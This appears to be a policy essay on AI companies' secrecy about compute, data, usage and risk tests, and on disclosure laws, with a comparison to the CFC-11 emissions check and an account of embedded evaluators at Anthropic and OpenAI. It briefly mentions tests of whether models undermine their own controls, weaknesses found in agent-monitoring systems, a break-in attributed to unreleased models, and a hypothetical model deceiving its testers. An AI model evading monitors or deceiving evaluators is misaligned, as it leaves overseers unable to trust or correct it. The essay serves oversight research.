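*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose about their main foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes, like those behind ChatGPT. The index has 100 yes-or-no criteria worth one point each, such as whether the company discloses the compute used in the final training run. Thirty-four criteria cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its tests, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

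Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each criterion separately, agreed 89 per cent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. IBM's disclosures are of little use for tracking the frontier, since the company put the total cost of one of its Granite models at only $10 million.

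| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Compute | 26% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks and risk tests | 32% |
| Abilities and ability tests | 40% |
| Release process | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |

Companies are fairly open about the rules for customers and secretive about the quantities that a trend line needs.

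The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but these figures do not form an observational record. Only 9 of the 100 criteria stayed the same in 2025. Another 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of them stricter. The list of companies also changed. The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method, since companies could for the first time submit information they had not published before.

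There is better evidence that companies have become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025, and the number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 to 7. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Harder criteria can't easily explain all of that drop, because Amazon lost only two points under the same criteria.

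### Compute and data

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on the whole topic of compute. Developers also disclosed the least about the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute. So estimates of compute are likely to be least accurate for the largest models, which matter most to regulators.

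Public counts of AI models miss some models entirely. Epoch AI's counts of models above a given size cover publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate. Its older page *Large-Scale AI Models* explains that relying on known compute would leave out Claude 3 and Sora, so staff also list models that probably belong. Epoch AI looks for models above 10²⁵ FLOP among recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, which would not reveal a model that a company uses only internally.

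Estimates of a company's total computing power are even less precise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total is equivalent to around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so the estimate for OpenAI ranges from about 2 million to 3 million chips.

Companies are most secretive about their training data. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the data's size and make-up, and only five disclosed even the size. When a company doesn't disclose the size, Epoch AI has to guess the number of tokens, and a guess that is three times too high makes its compute estimate three times too high as well. The contents of the data also matter for risk. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats, but an outsider can't tell whether a company has done this.

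Developers can release a model for download and still keep details of its training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that such disclosure is possible by releasing a national model with its data and training code.

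### Experiments

Before the final training run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Public compute figures usually cover only the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated how much compute those figures leave out at three companies.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
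|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Total spending was therefore roughly four to ten times what the final runs cost. The gap in computing operations may be smaller, because chips spend more time idle during experiments. All three shares are uncertain, and Epoch AI had to piece together OpenAI's figure from press reports and its own cost estimates.

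The share also varies between companies. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent $2 million of its $10 million on the final pre-training run, close to the pattern in the table. The company Writer reported roughly the reverse, with about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development.

The public series could distort the trend in R&D compute spending if the share that goes to final training runs changes. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on R&D compute one year, with 20 per cent going to final runs, and $2 billion the next year, with 10 per cent going to final runs. It spends $200 million on final runs in both years, so the public series would look flat even though the company's R&D compute spending doubled.

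### Usage and safety tests

No company in the index gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Researchers rely on surveys and on whatever user numbers companies announce. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. In July, the UN Panel reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI. Usage probably grew in between, but the two figures measure different things, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from them.

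Anthropic has published more about usage than most AI companies, including an analysis of a million consumer conversations, but that covers only its own customers. The UN Panel points out that companies have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. When people download a model and run it themselves, even the developer can't see how they use it.

Companies publish far more about what their models can do than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of their models' abilities, which help sell the product, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Only IBM provided the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

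The public record relies on benchmarks and on the results that companies choose to report, which can make models look better than they are. A model that has seen the test questions during training may remember the answers, and none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Each company can also use its own tests for risks and change them between models, so a better result may only reflect an easier test.

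### Unreleased models

Public rankings cover models that outsiders can use. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of one ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell.

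Mills relied on more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. In both cases, an event showed the public what the models could do before any benchmark did.

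If the best internal model were always six months ahead of the best public one, and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the internal model's horizon would be about 3.2 times as long. The public chart would still show the right growth rate, because every point would be six months late.

When the delay changes, the public chart shows the wrong growth rate. If the delay lengthened from three months to nine over a year, the chart would show only six months of progress for that year, and a tenfold increase would look like about a threefold one. A government might conclude that AI progress was slowing when companies were only waiting longer to release it.

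This could well happen. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, while an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The UN Panel notes that leading developers already restrict models that exceed risk thresholds they set themselves. METR has measured some internal models from inside the companies, but it can't publish everything it sees.

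### What the law requires

Several laws now make AI companies disclose some of this, but much of the information goes only to regulators.

| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | A summary of the training content | Training compute, energy use, details of the data and test results on request; serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use |
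| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety framework | Critical safety incidents |

The EU's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute, and the European Commission's AI Office can request those records. The Office can therefore obtain figures that Epoch AI has to estimate, but it must keep trade secrets confidential. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

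The public summary of training content is much vaguer. The Commission's template lets a developer report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Llama 3.1 was already in the top band in 2024. Most frontier models since then probably are too, so the bands can't show a trend.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In the transparency index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, and the difference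 came mostly from things like usage policies. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

California's SB 53 covers internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports within 15 days and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally, but the public has no right to see these reports or summaries.

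New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

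None of these four laws would produce public figures on compute, usage or ability that readers could compare from year to year. A safety framework is a statement of policy, and each company summarises its risks in its own way. The audits should help people judge whether companies do what they promise, but they do not measure AI.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. This will be the closest thing to a regular data series. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A report of no incidents could therefore mean that the year was safe or that there were many break-ins but none caused physical harm.

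The European AI Office could make better use of information it is already entitled to by publishing the total training compute of all the large models notified each year, without naming any company. The Act doesn't require it to do this.

So far, securities law has been more useful than AI law for this purpose. Denain and Wu could include MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had to disclose their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Anthropic has since gone public too, and companies listed in the United States must publish accounts every quarter under common rules. However, Z.ai's figure covers computing services it bought from others but not the hardware it owns, and neither Chinese company separated spending on final training runs from spending on experiments, so Denain and Wu had to estimate the split.

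### Are the secrets justified?

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Bengio and colleagues accept that withholding information about training data can protect a company's intellectual property, its competitive position and the security of its model. Usage records contain people's medical worries and business plans, and a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them.

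The commercial case for secrecy is strongest for experimental results. If a company spends most of its money finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the cost. But the company could publish its total compute without revealing which experiments succeeded. Although rivals might still learn something about its budget and strategy, that would harm the company far less than revealing how to reproduce its results.

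The security argument also has limits. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for secrecy on other matters, yet they are among the eight of 13 companies that told the public how they protect their models from theft. Companies also have less respectable motives for secrecy, such as limiting their legal liability. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from saying what they trained on (Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion), and an injured customer could use a published risk test against them in court.

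Climate science also had to deal with private data. European weather services sold their readings, and oil companies did their own climate research. In 1979 Exxon equipped a tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. Its scientists published some of their work, but the company publicly cast doubt on climate science for years. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the projections in Exxon's internal documents and scientific papers with later temperatures and found that most had been accurate.

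Exxon may have delayed climate policy, but it could not keep the facts from other scientists, because nobody owned the atmosphere. By 1979, Keeling had been measuring its carbon dioxide for two decades. An AI company can keep its models and test results private because it owns them, and outsiders have no instrument that can measure how many operations it used to train a model.

Oil wells are a closer comparison, because their data also come from private equipment that rivals can't inspect. Norway makes companies hand over their measurements from exploration wells and generally publishes the raw data after two years. It can insist on this because the oil belongs to the state and companies need a licence to drill for it. A two-year delay for AI data would be far too long for a government that wanted to know what the newest models can do, but the data would still help correct the historical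 record. For example, GPT-4's entry in Epoch AI's database would no longer be a guess.

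## Can outsiders check AI companies' reports as the atmosphere checks governments' reports?

Climate negotiators, like outsiders assessing AI companies, depend on figures that interested parties report about themselves. No instrument measures everything a country emits, so each government calculates its own total and sends it to the UN in an emissions inventory. But outsiders can compare these inventories with the amount of gas that builds up in the air. In 2018 a comparison of this kind exposed a large breach of an environmental treaty.

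### How governments count emissions

The basic formula is simple:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity is something a government can count, such as tonnes of fuel or numbers of cattle. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit releases. Suppose a country burns 1 million tonnes of diesel in a year. By the IPCC's standard figures, a tonne of diesel contains 43 gigajoules of energy, and each gigajoule releases 74.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide:

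1,000,000 × 43 × 74.1 = 3.19 billion kilograms

The country therefore reports 3.19 million tonnes. This figure is fairly reliable, because governments count fuel carefully in order to tax it, and the carbon content of diesel varies little. Emissions from cattle are harder to estimate. A million dairy cows that each produce about 120 kilograms a year would add 120,000 tonnes of methane, but the IPCC warns that its standard factors for cattle may be wrong by 30 to 50 per cent. With a 50 per cent error, the true figure could be anywhere from 60,000 to 180,000 tonnes.

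The IPCC writes the guidelines for these calculations separately from its assessments. The main version dates from 2006, with a partial update in 2019. Under the guidelines, countries with little data can use the standard factors, but they should use national factors or detailed models for their largest sources.

Experts from other countries then review the inventories under the UN climate convention. They check that a government followed the guidelines, left nothing out and got the arithmetic right. They take no measurements, so they could easily miss a false production figure. The Paris Agreement extended regular reporting to nearly all countries, and its rules describe the reviews as "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". A government can also stop reporting, and in April 2025 the United States missed the deadline for its annual inventory.

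### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is a synthetic gas once used in refrigerators and insulating foam. It destroys ozone and is a greenhouse gas thousands of times as powerful as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production by 2010. They report their own production, and the total they reported was close to zero from 2006 onward.

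Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so emissions did not stop when production did. Scientists can calculate the global total from the air:

emissions = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed

Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys roughly 2 per cent of the atmosphere's CFC-11 each year. Without emissions, a concentration of 230 parts per trillion would therefore fall by about 4.6 parts per trillion in a year. A slower fall means that someone is still emitting the gas or that it is leaking from old equipment such as refrigerators.

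In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Demolition of old buildings might have explained some of the rise, but leaks from old products would have had to speed up implausibly fast to explain all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a northern source. Other pollutants that reached Mauna Loa with the gas suggested that it came from eastern Asia.

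Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down the source in 2019. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 readings jump when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. They ran a weather model backwards to work out where the air had been. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and it explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

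By then journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas because it was cheap. China stepped up its inspections. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level.

The atmospheric measurements exposed a rise that the production reports alone would never have revealed, but the check was slow and incomplete. About five years passed between the start of the rise and the publication of the finding. Too few stations could detect emissions from other regions to locate the rest of the increase, and no air sample could identify a particular factory.

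### Where air and inventories still disagree

CFC-11 was an easy case in one respect, because it has no natural source. Forests and soils absorb and release far more carbon dioxide than most countries emit from burning fuel, so air samples are much less useful for checking one country's carbon dioxide emissions.

Methane inventories are often too low. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues combined ground and aircraft measurements and estimated that the American oil and gas industry had emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 per cent more than the official inventory estimate. They thought the inventory's methods missed large leaks from equipment that was not working normally.

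For example, suppose 95 wells each leak 1 kilogram an hour and five faulty wells each leak 50. The true average is 3.45 kilograms an hour. If inspectors sample none of the faulty wells, they will set the emission factor at 1, and the inventory will include less than a third of the actual emissions even if everyone reports honestly. Outside measurements can therefore find honest mistakes as well as fraud.

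All these checks work because every emitter's gas enters the same atmosphere, which anyone may sample. The scientists on Jeju and Hateruma could measure the gas without China's permission, even if the owner of a foam factory hid the drums.

### What could outsiders measure in AI?

AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, because a company can train, test and use a model without releasing anything that outsiders could sample. But training takes large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few companies can make, and each of these gives outsiders something to measure.

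Data centres are the easiest to find. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so analysts count the cooling units in satellite images and estimate how much heat the units can remove. Suppose an image shows 600 units that can each remove 2 megawatts, and one in six is a spare. The other 500 can remove 1 gigawatt, so the building can run about 1 gigawatt of computing equipment.

The number of chips is less certain because the image doesn't show which type is inside. An Nvidia H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so the building could hold about 770,000 of them. A newer Nvidia Blackwell chip uses about 1.8 kilowatts but does roughly two and a half times as much work, so 1 gigawatt of those would do as much work as about 1.4 million H100s.

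Even so, this sets an upper limit on how much computation a training run in the building could use. At 40 per cent utilisation, the limit would be between 2.4 × 10²⁷ and 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 90 days. The actual run could be much smaller. If the company spent nine-tenths of the time on experiments and customers, the run would use a tenth of the limit. A company can also spread one run across several sites or rent space in somebody else's building.

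Permits add details that images lack, such as planned power capacity and the number of generators, but they are also self-reports. Outsiders have used thermal images to contradict official accounts. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, took aerial thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis. The city's mayor had said 15 gas turbines were running there, but the images showed heat from at least 33. This is the closest AI has come to the CFC-11 case, although it concerned air pollution and provided no information about the models.

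Coverage is a bigger problem than precision. When Epoch AI launched its satellite tracker of large data centres in November 2025, it covered only about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

Chip sales cover much more of the total. Nvidia publishes its data-centre revenue every quarter, and analysts divide this by an estimated price to work out how many chips it sold. Sales of $40 billion would mean 1.6 million chips at an average price of $25,000, but 1 million at $40,000. Sales figures rarely show who ended up with the chips, and they leave out the many chips that Google designs and keeps for its own data centres.

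Smuggled chips are even harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's computing power is fairly narrow by comparison.

Electricity use would show how hard a data centre is working, which a photograph of its roof can't. Large training runs make demand swing as thousands of chips calculate and pause together. But power companies usually keep customers' readings confidential, and a site with its own turbines may take little from the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. It based most of that estimate on equipment shipments, because nobody collects meter readings from every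 site. Its projection for 2028 ranged from 325 to 580 terawatt-hours, partly because future chip shipments are uncertain. These figures all combine the electricity used for training with the electricity used for serving customers.

Tests of released models are the nearest thing to an air sample, since anyone with an account can run them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released the following April and got about 10 per cent. OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different version of the model, so the announced score was not necessarily false, but customers could not buy the model that OpenAI had tested.

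Such tests cannot cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it would like to do more evaluation inside AI companies, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

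Together, outside measurements can usefully limit estimates of how much computing a company could be doing, but they give the public very little information about what the company has learned from it. To find that out, outsiders need access to the company, and so far they have mostly needed its invitation to get it.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed example. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*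 (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, but METR did not determine which.

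METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders could hardly have ruled that out, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

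The public can check little of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It could not discuss some items, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence. In the CFC-11 case, by contrast, other researchers could work from the published measurements.

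Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

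Still, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found something that outsiders would have missed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

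The public sentence was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been far more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Employee-like access

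On 15 October, while that work was still going on, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use the company's equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

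Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. This is a sensible way to judge a particular risk, but it does much less for public trend data, because Epoch AI would still have to estimate the compute and training information that companies keep private.

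Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

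Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of what METR has done with its access. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. METR also lists among its publications three-week exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI that found new weaknesses in the companies' systems for monitoring AI agents. Friendly evaluators can evidently publish unwelcome findings, though they have no guarantee that a company will invite them back.

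### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower programme of four assessors, each with its own subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; needs confirmation before publishing what employees say |
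| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the choice of assessors good and the investigations valuable, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

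The publication terms are better than giving OpenAI a simple veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

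Other terms are more troubling. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers may not learn what. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. A worried employee is unlikely to speak freely under that rule.

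Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are pilots, so the terms may improve. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the two have not agreed on the details.

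The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for public evidence, because outsiders can't test those models themselves. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds that this model deceives its testers far more often than the released ones do, the safety committee will learn of it but the public won't.

### Can an invited check replace an uninvited one?

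Invited evaluators can learn things that satellites and chip counts would not show. METR compared the public and private versions of a company's report, and Apollo will examine training data and unreleased models. Even a perfect count of Anthropic's chips would not have revealed that AI was speeding up the company's research.

But the company decides who comes in, what they examine and how long they stay, and it can redact the evidence afterwards. When Anthropic dropped the compute check, METR could only report that the check had been dropped. China, by contrast, could not have cancelled the measurements on Jeju. It could have refused to act on them, but everyone would still have known about the gas.

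In the CFC-11 case, air samples showed that somebody was breaking the treaty and roughly where, but people had to visit factories to find out who and stop them. Some people can now check AI companies from the inside, but no outside measurement would show them that they were looking in the wrong place, or show the public that they had missed something.

Companies could narrow this gap fairly easily, without disclosing any experiments. An evaluator could compare a company's internal record of its total compute with outside estimates from chip sales and satellite images, then publish only whether the two agree within, say, 30 per cent. Rivals would learn little, and Epoch AI would find out how accurate its estimates are. METR could also use one method to measure research acceleration at several companies, so that readers could compare the results.

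Evaluators would still need companies' consent, and only a law can change that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls for independent evaluation and tiered disclosure. Under such a system, a regulator could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted while the public saw a summary, and a company could not end an inspection because it disliked the questions. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which is a start, but they will mainly test whether companies keep their own promises.

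Without such powers, invited checks will also give a skewed picture of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in evaluators and been criticized for what the evaluators found. A company that invites nobody avoids that criticism and may look safer than its more open rivals. A government that stops filing inventories gains no such advantage, because its emissions still enter the air that everyone else measures.

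## Can a scientific assessment keep pace with AI?

Even an evaluator working inside an AI company has to stop collecting evidence at some point and write it up. The IPCC's 2021 report stopped accepting papers six months before it came out, and the climate barely changed in the meantime. The two AI assessments are quicker. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for a report that came out on 3 February 2026, and the UN Panel published its first report four months after its first meeting. But each report becomes less accurate after it is published, and governments have to rely on it until the next one.

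### How far behind is an eight-month-old report?

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, this formula gives the ratio of the true figure to the published one:

factor = 2^(age of evidence ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every 4.6 months, near the fast end of the United Nations report's range of four to seven months. In eight months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(8/4.6), or about 3.3. If the report gives a length of two hours, the best agents could complete tasks of about six hours and 40 minutes eight months later.

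| Age of evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 14 months | 4.0 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

The Safety Report's evidence was about two months old on release and will be about 14 months old when a yearly successor is due. The last column uses METR's latest doubling time.

Carbon dioxide averaged 427.0 ppm in 2025 and has been rising by about 2.61 ppm a year, or 0.6 per cent. Over a six-year IPCC cycle that adds 6 × 2.61 = 15.7 ppm, so the published level ends up less than 4 per cent too low. Warming depends on the rise above the pre-industrial level of roughly 280 ppm, and relative to that rise the error is about 11 per cent. That is still far smaller than the change in AI over the same period.

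The factor by which AI has improved also depends on the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, or 10 points in eight months, and GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The same progress can look like a threefold jump on one scale and a modest step on another, and a minister can't tell from either whether anything dangerous has become possible.

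Anyone reading the 2021 IPCC report can replace its outdated carbon dioxide concentration with this month's in a minute, and the report's explanation of how much warming follows will still be useful. The IPCC gave the same range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide (1.5 to 4.5°C) in 1990 and in 2013, although the concentration had risen by about 40 ppm in between.

With AI, readers can make this correction only if they know the growth rate. Bengio and colleagues gave a doubling time of about seven months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.2 over eight months. If the true doubling time was 3.6 months, a reader who corrected for growth using their rate would still get less than half the true value.

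A lag in understanding is harder to fix, because no calculation can correct for it. If nobody knows whether success on long test tasks means a model is dangerous outside the test, a newer score won't be enough to find out.

### FrontierMath in February and July

Scores on the mathematics test FrontierMath show how quickly a published figure can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored about 25 per cent. They also cited a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert forecast was 55 per cent by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. Five months later, the United Nations report gave a best score of 88 per cent.

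AI seems to have passed the forecast for 2030 less than six months after the report came out. Most of that progress is real, but the two scores almost certainly come from different versions of the test.

The problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate level to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and those in Tier 4 are research-level mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its staff then checked the flags by hand and released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that they corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, they corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent.

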